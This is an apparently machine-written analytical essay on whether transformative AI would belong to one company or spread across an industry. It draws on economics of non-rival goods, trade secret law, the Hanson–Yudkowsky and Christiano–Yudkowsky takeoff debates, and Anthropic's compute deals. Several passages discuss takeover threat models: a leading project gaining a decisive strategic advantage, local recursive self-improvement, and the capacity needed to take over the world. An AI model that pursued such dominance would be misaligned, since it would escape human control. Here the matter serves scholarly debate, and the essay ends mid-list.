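# Whether transformative AI would belong to one company or become shared knowledge

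## What can be owned in a new technology

Transformative AI is future artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect such AI have long disagreed about who would have it. Some think a single developer will find the key ideas and keep them to itself long enough to pull far ahead of everyone else. Others think many companies will learn the same methods at roughly the same time, as happened in many older industries. The two groups therefore expect different numbers of organisations to control the technology, and a different gap between the first and the second.

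Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is widely used but loose. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across it misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous; one relies on changes in "economically useful work" without making clear what counts. The definition also picks out AI by its effects, which matters more for ownership than its vagueness does, because it leaves open whether the cause would be one program on one company's machines or a thousand similar programs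 from competing suppliers.

### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A sandwich is both. A space in a shopping-centre car park is rival but in practice not excludable, because policing it costs more than the space is worth.

The car park example comes from *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), which uses the two properties to explain what is unusual about technology. A design for a new product is non-rival because, once it exists, any number of factories can use it at the same time. Copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. Whether the design is excludable is a separate question that depends on both law and engineering. For example, a law can forbid people to copy a computer program, or encryption can prevent them from doing so.

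Romer worked through a case. A company spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need a second design. Write A for the designs, X for the rival inputs (factories and workers) and F for output, and this becomes

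F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

Suppose the company had also put 20,000 hours into the design instead of 10,000 and got a 30-megabyte drive. Doubling every input would then have tripled the storage it made, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

If competitors can copy the design freely, they push the price down to the cost of making one more drive. Revenue then just covers the wages and the interest on the factory, leaving nothing to pay for the engineering hours. So a company will generally pay for research only if it can, to some degree, keep others from using the results. Romer summarized this by calling technology a non-rival, *partially* excludable good. Much of the argument about AI is over how fully others could be excluded, and for how long.

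### Five layers

Whether transformative AI would belong to one company or become shared knowledge has no single answer, because an AI system has at least five parts, and a company can keep any one of them private while others circulate.

1. The published idea. Once a method is in print, anyone can use it and nobody can easily take it back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.
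2. The know-how. This is what the builders have learned by doing the work. They have never written down some of it (the usual term for that part is tacit knowledge), and the rest sits in internal notes. Romer contrasted a design with a person's ability to add. The ability stays with the person, who cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. Skill of this sort is rival, and it leaves the building when the employee does.
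3. The trained weights and the data. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. They fit Romer's scheme a little awkwardly. They hold something like a skill, but in a file that copies as cheaply as a design does.
4. The computing power. Chips are ordinary rival goods. While one company is using a chip's capacity another cannot, and the owner can shut a user out by unplugging the machine. Very large installations are also scarce: *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate of about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
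5. Access to the finished product. A developer can let people use a model without handing over any part of it, and can withdraw the permission later.

Releasing one layer may achieve little without the others. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a component available from making it accessible, which also requires resources and a usable form. Anyone may download the weights of an openly released model, but someone with only a laptop can do little with a very large one.

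### Patents and trade secrets

An inventor who wants to exclude others has two main legal tools, and they treat disclosure in opposite ways.

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention, in return for publishing how it works. In the United States, the right generally lasts 20 years from the date of filing, according to the USPTO, the federal patent office. According to the government guide *What is a Patent*, a US patent has effect only in the United States and its territories, and an inventor must apply separately in each country. Where a patent applies, it holds even against someone who later made the same invention independently.

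A trade secret requires no disclosure. The federal statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), requires that the owner take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The law then protects the owner against theft, bribery, espionage and breaches of confidence, but not against independent discovery or reverse engineering, in which a competitor takes the product apart to work out how it was made. The protection has no expiry date, but it ends once the information becomes public.

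The US Supreme Court compared the two tools in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). The facts of the case show the layers separating in an industry much simpler than AI. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. It did not patent the process, but it had its employees sign agreements not to disclose what they learned. Some of them left and formed or joined a new company, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970, matching in about eight months what had taken Harshaw 17 years.

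In the vocabulary that writers on innovation use, Harshaw was the incumbent, a company already established in the market, and Bicron was an entrant, a company new to it. (An entrant may be newly founded or may arrive from another industry. One whose founders came out of an existing company in the same field, as Bicron's did, is a spinoff.)

The trial court barred the former employees from using 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed, and the Supreme Court held that patent law did not displace trade secret protection. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, called patent law a barrier and trade secret law, by comparison, a sieve. He gave two reasons to think secrets do not last. If one person does not make a discovery, someone else probably will soon. And once a product is in public use, competitors know the problem has a solution, which may spur them to look harder for it. He concluded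 that hardly any inventor with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy instead.

Harshaw's own case fits that conclusion poorly. The company chose secrecy even though Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought it virtually certain that the process was patentable. Justice Marshall, who agreed with the result, thought secrecy was obviously attractive because a secret can outlast any patent. The facts also give little support to the point about rediscovery. The Court's account mentions no competitor that grew such a crystal unaided between 1966 and 1970, and the company that did grow one employed former Harshaw staff.

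Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, facts that an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, but skills and talents developed on the job are not. The law therefore protects only the part of the know-how layer that somebody could in principle write down, and employees who leave may lawfully take the rest with them.

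### One language model, layer by layer

Claude, the family of language models made by the company Anthropic, shows how differently the layers of one product can stand.

Like nearly all large language models, Claude is a transformer, a type of neural network whose basic design Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues published in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer relates the words of a passage to one another through a mechanism called attention. Many earlier networks had to process text one step at a time, which made training slow, but a transformer can do much of the work in parallel.

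Google, where most of the Transformer's inventors worked, also patented it. The US patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), traces back to an application of 23 May 2017, twenty days before the date on the paper. Counting 20 years from the international filing in 2018, it would run until about May 2038. A patented idea can still be shared in practice, and competitors have used this one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style" model. Google may have chosen not to enforce the patent, or licensed it, or the claims may not cover later designs (the abstract describes a network with an encoder, which many later language models lack).

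The know-how is mostly private. Anthropic publishes no complete recipe for Claude, and this has become normal among leading developers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* is unusually explicit about what it leaves out. It names the model's family of designs but withholds its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Someone with only the 2017 paper has the idea but lacks nearly all of these details.

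Claude's weights are closed too. Customers send text to a server and get text back, while the weights stay with Anthropic and the companies that host the model for it. Other developers release some parts of a model and withhold others. Meta published the architecture and weights of Llama 2 but, as *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out, not the code or the reward model for the final stage of training. (A reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer uses its scores to adjust the language model.) Anyone could therefore run Llama 2, but nobody outside Meta could repeat exactly how it was made. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that outsiders also need all of the original training data to reproduce the same model, and that developers may withhold that data over intellectual property, consent or privacy.

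Most of the computing power belongs to other companies. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same post lists arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, reports that the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives the running total in its title.

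SpaceX is a competitor, since it absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and develops its own models. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk said he was willing to lease out Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to a newer site. The machines are rival in the economist's sense, because SpaceX could rent out all of Colossus 1 only after it had stopped needing them, whereas two companies can build on the transformer at the same time.

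Finally, access is open to the paying public through subscriptions and through an interface that lets programmers build Claude into their own software, but Anthropic limits how much customers can use. Before the SpaceX deal, it had been rationing use because it was short of computing capacity. On the day it announced the new capacity, it doubled the five-hour limits on its programming tool for most paid plans.

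### Makers and users

Diffusion, the spread of a technology, covers two processes that can occur separately. More producers may learn to make the technology, and the delay between one developer's achievement and a competitor's matching it is called the imitation lag. For the 17-inch crystal, this lag was about four years. More people may also start using the technology, which is usually called adoption.

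According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the accounting firm PwC will roll out Claude tools, first to its US teams and eventually towards a global workforce of hundreds of thousands. If the plan goes through, it will greatly increase adoption without changing the number of companies able to build a model like Claude. With the crystals, by contrast, Bicron's success doubled the number of known producers, whether or not demand grew. How widely AI is used is therefore poor evidence of how many companies can make it, and vice versa.

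This is also why "one company owns it" and "everyone has it" can both be true of the same system. The transformer paper is public, and anyone who pays can use Claude in the places where Anthropic sells it. Only Anthropic decides what happens to Claude's weights, and it runs them largely on machines it does not own.

Which layer matters most depends on the concern. If the concern is who could direct a transformative system or switch it off, the weights and computing power matter most, and a subscriber has very little say. If the concern is how soon a second company could build an equal system, know-how matters much more, because the basic idea may already be in print and chips are for sale or rent to anyone who can afford them. A developer could also sell one model to the public and keep a stronger one for itself, and then wide access would reveal almost nothing about the size of its lead.

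## The case that one developer will hold the key knowledge

The case for a single leading developer rests mostly on know-how. Its supporters think whoever builds transformative AI will know something that competitors do not know and will not learn in time. They accept that published ideas circulate and that chips are for sale.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI), has argued in two different ways that one developer will hold the key knowledge. In 2008 he claimed that one AI's improvements would be hard to transfer to another. In 2021 he claimed that not all developers would be pursuing the right approach, an argument that has held up better than the first.

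### Why improvements might stay inside one project

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected this to happen locally, inside one project, while the rest of the world advanced far more slowly.

Economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to show why he found it implausible that one developer would hold the key knowledge. UberTool has tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself and stays closed until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs better AI is unlike a company with good tools, because its output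 directly improves the AI doing the designing.

Speed alone does not keep an improvement private, though. If AIs could trade improvements, many projects would advance together. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because of the way AI programs store what they have learned. If two AIs with identical source code each saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Two AIs with different designs would have even more trouble sharing what they had learned. He pointed out that a programmer starting a new system in 2008 could obtain raw data, such as a database of chess games, but could not buy knowledge that was ready to plug in.

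He thought the same barrier applied to changes in code, because an AI can alter its own program much more easily than it can sell the alteration to an AI with a different program. He granted that general insights would be easier to share, but said that only a few algorithms had ever come into wide use. He also argued that an AI able to understand and apply a general insight would already be capable of doing AI research, so the fast rise should have begun somewhere by then.

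Yudkowsky stated that this argument depended on AI projects continuing to use designs as incompatible as those he saw in 2008. That is largely no longer the case. Competing companies now build on the same published design, the transformer, and anyone can download the trained weights of some models, which are close to the ready-made knowledge that nobody could buy in 2008. Leading developers' training methods may still differ a good deal, but this is now because of what companies choose to disclose, rather than because their AI systems are too incompatible to share knowledge.

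Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed secrecy only briefly. Hanson said that if the rise took two years and outsiders could see the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

### The argument from secrets

By 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be gradual. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, explains that the outcome of a slow takeoff depends on competition among many companies and governments, whereas in a fast one whoever has the first such AI controls the process. Christiano did not rule out a fast takeoff and gave it about one chance in three.

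Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in an online chat that September. Afterwards, Yudkowsky described what he thought Christiano's view assumed, using an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, whose book *Zero to One* (2014) has a chapter on secrets. A secret in this sense is something that people could discover but that few yet know or believe. In Yudkowsky's retelling, Thiel holds that people must believe in secrets to innovate, and that innovation slowed when they came to think that everything was either common knowledge or impossible to discover.

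Unlike a trade secret, a secret of this kind does not have to be hidden by anyone. It can even be in print, if nearly everyone who reads it fails to see its value. The transformer may have been such a secret for a while. In a follow-up discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said he would not have guessed the transformer's importance from a description, and Christiano doubted that anyone could have.

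The argument has four steps:

1. Some valuable facts about how to build AI are discoverable but not widely known.
2. Heavy investment in AI as a whole does not ensure that several developers are investing in the particular approach that leads to transformative AI.
3. One developer could therefore spend $1 billion on computing for that approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.
4. The last missing pieces make most of the difference, so competitors with nearly all of the same technology may have very little of its power.

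Yudkowsky gave the first three steps together. The fourth comes from elsewhere in the same exchange, but the conclusion depends on it. Without it, a tenfold lead in spending might buy only a somewhat better product. Christiano broadly accepted that his view ruled out the third step, which made the disagreement fairly specific, though he wanted a more precise definition of the approach in question.

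Yudkowsky thought that denying the third step requires believing that many powerful organisations will know the right path, know how profitable it is, and have started down it as early as they could. He did not think real institutions behave like this. If they did, someone would have calculated the profits from a fast vaccine in a pandemic, and mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19. He also noted that shares connected with the Chinese property company Evergrande were falling sharply that week, although he had been reading about its troubles for several weeks. Stock markets have far more participants than AI and are far easier to join. If even they react late, he saw no reason to expect investment in AI to arrive early and smoothly.

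These cases are decent evidence that investors as a group miss things, but weaker evidence that exactly one developer will see what all the others have missed. In the vaccine case, nobody had the factories ready. One company can end up with the key knowledge only if insight is very unevenly spread as well as scarce, and Yudkowsky relied on examples from the history of technology to argue that it is unevenly spread.

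### What the examples are meant to show

Several of the examples support the second step, that investment in a field may not fund the approach that works. Spending on the Wright Flyer was tiny compared with all the research then going into machines for travel, and spending on the first atomic pile was small compared with all military research. Yudkowsky made the same point about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. Other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of around 15 people with a large corporation's specialised chips was trying to build a similar system.

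Another of Yudkowsky's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He supposed that precedents for its parts were scattered around the field, but thought that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated. Of all his examples, this is the closest to a claim about know-how, since a competitor could have read every relevant paper and still been unable to build the program.

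Other examples support the fourth step. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's essay repeatedly assumed that something with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He added that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

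Yudkowsky thought that AI which improves AI would have a threshold like that of an atomic pile. In a pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor *k* is the ratio of each generation's size to that of the one before. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is the starting number times *k* to the power *n*. Yudkowsky compared two piles with almost identical engineering, one with *k* = 0.999 and the other with *k* = 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first has about one 22,000th of the neutrons it began with, and the second has about 22,000 times as many.

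The examples of Amazon and Bitcoin support the argument less than Yudkowsky wanted. Bitcoin's inventor published the design and anyone could copy the software, so competitors had the idea too, and something else kept Bitcoin ahead. Other retailers could likewise study Amazon's website. Both cases suggest that the first success can take most of a market, but this is evidence about profit and only weak evidence about who holds the knowledge. The 95% is also only a figure of speech, because nobody can count the ideas in a company.

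A comment by the writer Gwern, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, gives the fourth step better support. OpenAI's GPT models had improved fairly smoothly on a standard test of predicting text, but no one could tell from the score in advance when a model would stop being a toy and become useful. A competitor slightly behind on the test could therefore be far behind, for a time, in what its model could do.

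Christiano had two general replies. He said that big jumps come in areas where few people work, and that few people work there because the results do not yet matter much. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where many people were working, he saw only slow, laborious progress. He also said that first versions are weak. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and as it improved, aviation became more like an industry. An inventor with a crude first version may therefore have no competitors, but will probably have some before the invention is worth much.

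The second reply works better against the Flyer than against the atomic pile and the bomb that followed. Christiano conceded that nuclear weapons were further towards Yudkowsky's end of the spectrum than almost anything else, and called them the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. He had little answer to the example of AlphaFold 2, saying he had no idea what it was good for and guessing that its value was small.

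### The dispute over AlphaGo

AlphaGo received the most attention because the two men could quantify its improvement over earlier programs. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. By his account, Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a fixed step in playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. About four years later, the first announced version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. On these figures, AlphaGo roughly matched the earlier trend.

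Its successor, which Christiano called AlphaZero, was well ahead of trend. He measured this with Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind put the new system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years' worth of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of trend. Christiano took off at least two years for the extra hardware used in play, and thought the rating method somewhat overrated a system that had learned by playing against itself. Over the conversation, he raised his estimate of the lead from five or six years to about ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger.

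He said the jump happened because progress in Go had depended on individual programmers until a large laboratory took it up. Investment had been extremely low, so a serious effort could make many years of progress at once. He did not think this could happen in a field where large laboratories were already competing.

Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of argument because, he said, someone looking back can usually find a measure on which the past looks smooth. He also did not remember anybody in AI announcing a year beforehand that programs were about to beat the professionals. Christiano answered that his graph of Go programs dated from 2014, before programs beat the professionals. Expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not disagreed with them at the time. The result did surprise people, but he could not fairly claim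 that his theory had predicted it.

On ownership, the two accounts of AlphaGo are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. In both, DeepMind got ahead because nobody else was making a comparable effort. Christiano in effect accepts the second step for fields with little money in them and rejects it for fields with a lot. Being ten years ahead of a trend is also different from being ten years ahead of competitors, because if others can learn how a program works, they may match it in far less time than the old trend would have taken.

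### If the path lies inside the gold rush

In a follow-up to his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky allowed that transformative AI might come from extending an approach whose first steps were once secret, made some people rich, and have since attracted dozens of competitors. He also thought it possible, though a bit less likely, that it would come from exactly the direction most people were already taking. The technological history he knew was usually about someone who departed a little from the popular forecast, but he acknowledged that historians may simply prefer those stories.

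He could also imagine progress as a long series of small improvements, with many companies investing $10 million at a time and all being right about the direction. He thought only a narrow set of highly competitive industries had ever worked this way, and he objected to treating it as the default. He added that even in such an industry one company can get ahead, as TSMC has in making chips.

In the later discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said how much spending on particular AI megaprojects would count as evidence for the crowded version. Once spending passed $50 billion, he said, an observer should begin to think that the world looked at least a little like the one Christiano described. If it reached $10 trillion, he thought Christiano's view would have predicted this perhaps 20 times more strongly than his own.

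AI companies are now committing sums above the lower figure. The Information puts Anthropic's computing deals alone at about ten times that amount. The comparison is loose, because these are commitments, not money already spent, and much of the capacity will presumably serve customers instead of training a single large system. Still, by Yudkowsky's own measure, the evidence has shifted somewhat towards Christiano's view.

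Visible spending on AI cannot settle whether one developer will hold the key knowledge. Yudkowsky also said that a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the decisive system was an odd prototype built outside that effort. This protects his argument from evidence about spending but also makes it hard to test. Christiano repeatedly complained that he could not get predictions from it that might fail before transformative AI arrived.

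Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a different case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). It suits a crowded field better because it does not require an approach that everyone else has overlooked. He argued that the improvements leading developers were making in private would be worth as much as a far larger stock of chips, so a competitor that could buy the chips but did not know the methods would fall behind. He called these methods algorithmic secrets. Unlike Thiel's secrets, they are methods a company knows to be valuable and deliberately hides.

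His claim depends on better security, however. He thought that security at the leading laboratories was much too weak to stop a determined foreign state, and that the methods would leak unless this changed. He was also mainly worried about China catching up with the United States, so several American companies could hold the secrets he had in mind. Protection against foreign spies would do little to stop employees from leaving to join or found a competitor, which is how Harshaw lost its lead in crystals.

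### How long the lead has to last

A company does not need to keep its methods private forever. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading project would gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. His answer depended on how long takeoff lasts compared with how far ahead of the next project the leader is when takeoff begins.

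If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before the second project begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the second project will begin when the first is only a twentieth of the way through, and others will probably follow. Bostrom looked at past races for important military and space technologies and found that the second country typically trailed the first by a few months to a few years. He concluded that a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave a single project on its own, and that a takeoff lasting decades probably would not. For anything in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

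The faster the takeoff someone expects, the less their case for a single developer depends on secrecy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years between AI below human level and AI above it, and Yudkowsky agreed. Almost any lead would be enough if the transition took two hours, and it would hardly matter how well the company guarded its methods, because nobody could copy them in that time. But if it took two years, which Cotra said was about what Christiano expected, the leader would have to stay ahead for longer than many companies have managed.

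Christiano thought the two-hour case could be set aside because an AI that can complete the rise in two years will come before one that can do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but they disagreed about whether it would arrive more than two years before the faster one. If it does, it will have finished its rise by the time the faster one exists, and competitors will have had two years to catch up with its owner.

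## The case that AI will develop as a shared industry

Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano both expect many developers to advance together, but for reasons that don't depend on each other. Hanson thinks capability consists of too many small pieces for one project to produce alone. Christiano thinks a technology attracts many competitors before it becomes powerful, so nobody is far ahead when it does.

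### Thousands of small insights

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is close to the plan of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But a head start in self-improving tools was not enough to put Engelbart far ahead of everyone else. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have saved him, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

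Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not sped up Engelbart's own engineering by much. He compared them to bonds that pay too little interest to buy many more bonds. An AI that improves itself might speed up its own development far more. This is a fair objection to comparing Engelbart's tools with AI, but it doesn't show that AI's improvements would be few and large, which is the claim Hanson was really disputing.

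Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its many small modular ones. If most improvement comes from content, and many developers with paying customers follow common standards, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. To break away, a project would need a run of powerful architectural insights that nobody else had. Even twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would improve it by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

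He explained why in a later comment. The world has roughly 10^10 people, so he guessed that a system would need about 10^10 times the capacity of one person to take it over. A project that began at the level of a single human would therefore need about 33 doublings in a row, and one that began lower would need more. The estimate is very rough, because a group's capability probably isn't the sum of its members' capabilities.

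When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, Hanson described a team and its competitors each having thirty insights that the other side lacks. He argued that insights leak in both directions, so the team's overall advantage stays small. He conceded that if only one insight mattered, one team might well have it before the others. Yudkowsky said the history of technology was full of teams that got far ahead, and Hanson answered that they got ahead on something narrow. Hanson thought intelligence was like the quality of a city, which lies in thousands of details. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

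Much of the disagreement is over which analogy is better. If intelligence is like a car, someone could have the only working engine. In a 2014 response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson criticized this idea by comparing it to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine on hearing that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and threatening the town with it.

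### Why sharing might beat secrecy

A large enough company could accumulate thousands of small insights in private, so small insights do not by themselves produce a shared industry. Hanson also needed to show that a project gains more from exchange than from secrecy.

In his post "Shared AI Wins", Hanson observes that new technologies first appear in many incompatible styles and later settle on one that comes to seem obvious. Inventors once built steam-powered cars, for example, and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. After one design wins, competitors work on small variations of it, so an improvement to one product is likely to suit the others. Hanson thought AI designs varied so much in 2008 because academics and visionaries were making them, and he expected commercial developers to try much harder to be compatible. In his view, loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups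 whose members can build on one another's improvements.

He added a financial argument in 2014. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, and the revenue pays for the next project. An isolated team stops others from building on its work, but it gives up that revenue and must innovate faster than the rest of the world with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. This argument has become weaker because a company such as Anthropic can sell the use of a model over the internet while keeping its weights and training methods private.

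Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for one group leaving all others behind was the human species, which far surpassed chimpanzees despite sharing most of their genes. Hanson thought this precedent supported his own view. Useful genes cannot easily cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy whatever made human brains better. People can copy one another, which he argued is why the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else than the first humans had. He asked what barrier would stop innovations from spreading among AIs. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that their designs would be incompatible, but most competing developers now build on the same design.

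Company policy can also be a barrier, and Hanson allowed for it. In one of his posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks, common standards and dependence on one another's products narrow the gap. Unequal resources widen it, as do advantages that build on earlier wins and products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Both kinds of factor are present in AI today. Developers use similar designs, and SpaceX profits when its competitor Anthropic does well because it rents Anthropic a data centre. But only a few companies can afford computing on that scale.

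Hanson also worried that developers might stop sharing simply because they expected the winner to take everything. Each company would then have a reason to withhold what it knows, and this secrecy would make it more likely that one of them wins outright. He suggested that competitors buy shares in one another, so that each would lose less if another came first.

### From innovation to industry

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff makes an argument that depends less on anyone's willingness to share. He claimed that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will make it first. He therefore expected very powerful AI to exist before incredibly powerful AI.

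In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano explained why he thought many people would in fact be trying. He argued that technology in general follows the pattern he had described for the Wright Flyer. An invention draws in competitors as it improves, they use up the easy improvements, and further progress becomes expensive and comes in smaller steps. By the time the technology has large effects, it is an industry, and the leader is only slightly ahead. Christiano based this on the generalisations that making things work takes a lot of labour and, a little less confidently, that bigger rewards attract more people.

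Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced AI would be more like an innovation or a performance measure for an entire industry, and Christiano accepted this description. Christiano expected AI to resemble early computers, modern semiconductors, aircraft, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels or genome sequencing. He thought Yudkowsky expected it to resemble nuclear weapons.

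Christiano thought even nuclear weapons were a less sudden development than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that he estimated accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. After a few more years and a few more tens of billions, he said, the bomb would have been a significant but not absurdly large improvement in destruction per dollar. This is good evidence against the idea that a small team in a basement could suddenly develop transformative AI, but weaker evidence about who would own the technology. The United States built the bomb by outspending everyone else, and for a time it was the only country that had one.

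Christiano saw deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a clear case of an innovation turning into an industry. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew attention to the method in 2012, was an impressive prototype. By 2021, he said, new ideas increasingly improved a model about as much as making it modestly larger did. If so, a company that doesn't know a competitor's trick can buy extra chips instead. Aschenbrenner's later argument about algorithmic secrets implies nearly the opposite. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to make up for not knowing a method, and the two men's guesses differed widely.

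Yudkowsky's main reply was that this story assumes investors already know the right path. Christiano said that more and more people could see the roadmap. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't imagined there was one, and asked whether human-level AI was thirty years away on Christiano's roadmap. Christiano conceded that the roadmap was less clear than the one for semiconductors, which he attributed to AI being a smaller field.

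Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly worse version of the technology would attract investment and competitors. He pointed out that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before. Likewise, an AI with most of the right parts may exist without producing the results that persuade a board to spend $100 million. He described a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations as economically almost worthless. If an almost complete version earns nothing, it attracts no investment or competitors, and whoever completes the technology may be the only one who has it.

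The history of language models supports Christiano on this point. The models attracted huge investment while they still made many mistakes, and several companies were competing to build them well before anybody claimed that they had transformed the world. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to any approach that doesn't yet work well enough to sell.

### Smooth progress without sharing, and sharing without smooth progress

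AI could easily progress gradually without many developers sharing the key ideas, but people often treat gradual progress and shared ideas as one claim. For example, a 2013 post on the economics blog Econlib sided with Hanson and predicted that any superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner".

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff doesn't depend on how many companies are responsible for the growth in world output. He predicted that output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. One company that owned all the best AI could raise output on exactly this schedule by selling its services.

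A lead can also grow without any sudden jump. Suppose two developers start level and keep their methods secret, and one improves its system by 20% a month while the other manages 10%. Although both progress steadily, after two years the faster one is ahead by a factor of (1.2/1.1)^24, or about eight.

A sudden advance can reach everyone at once if its inventors publish it, as Google's researchers did with the transformer. Hanson thought history suggested watching for a shift, sometime in the next century, to a world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. He put the present doubling time at about fifteen years, so the new one would be between five days and eight weeks. But he found it implausible that one project would have all this growth to itself.

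In 2008 Yudkowsky described three situations that help to separate the two claims:

- Progress may be smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares.
- It may be steep enough that sharing decides the outcome. Developers who trade technology stay roughly level, but if they stop, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth.
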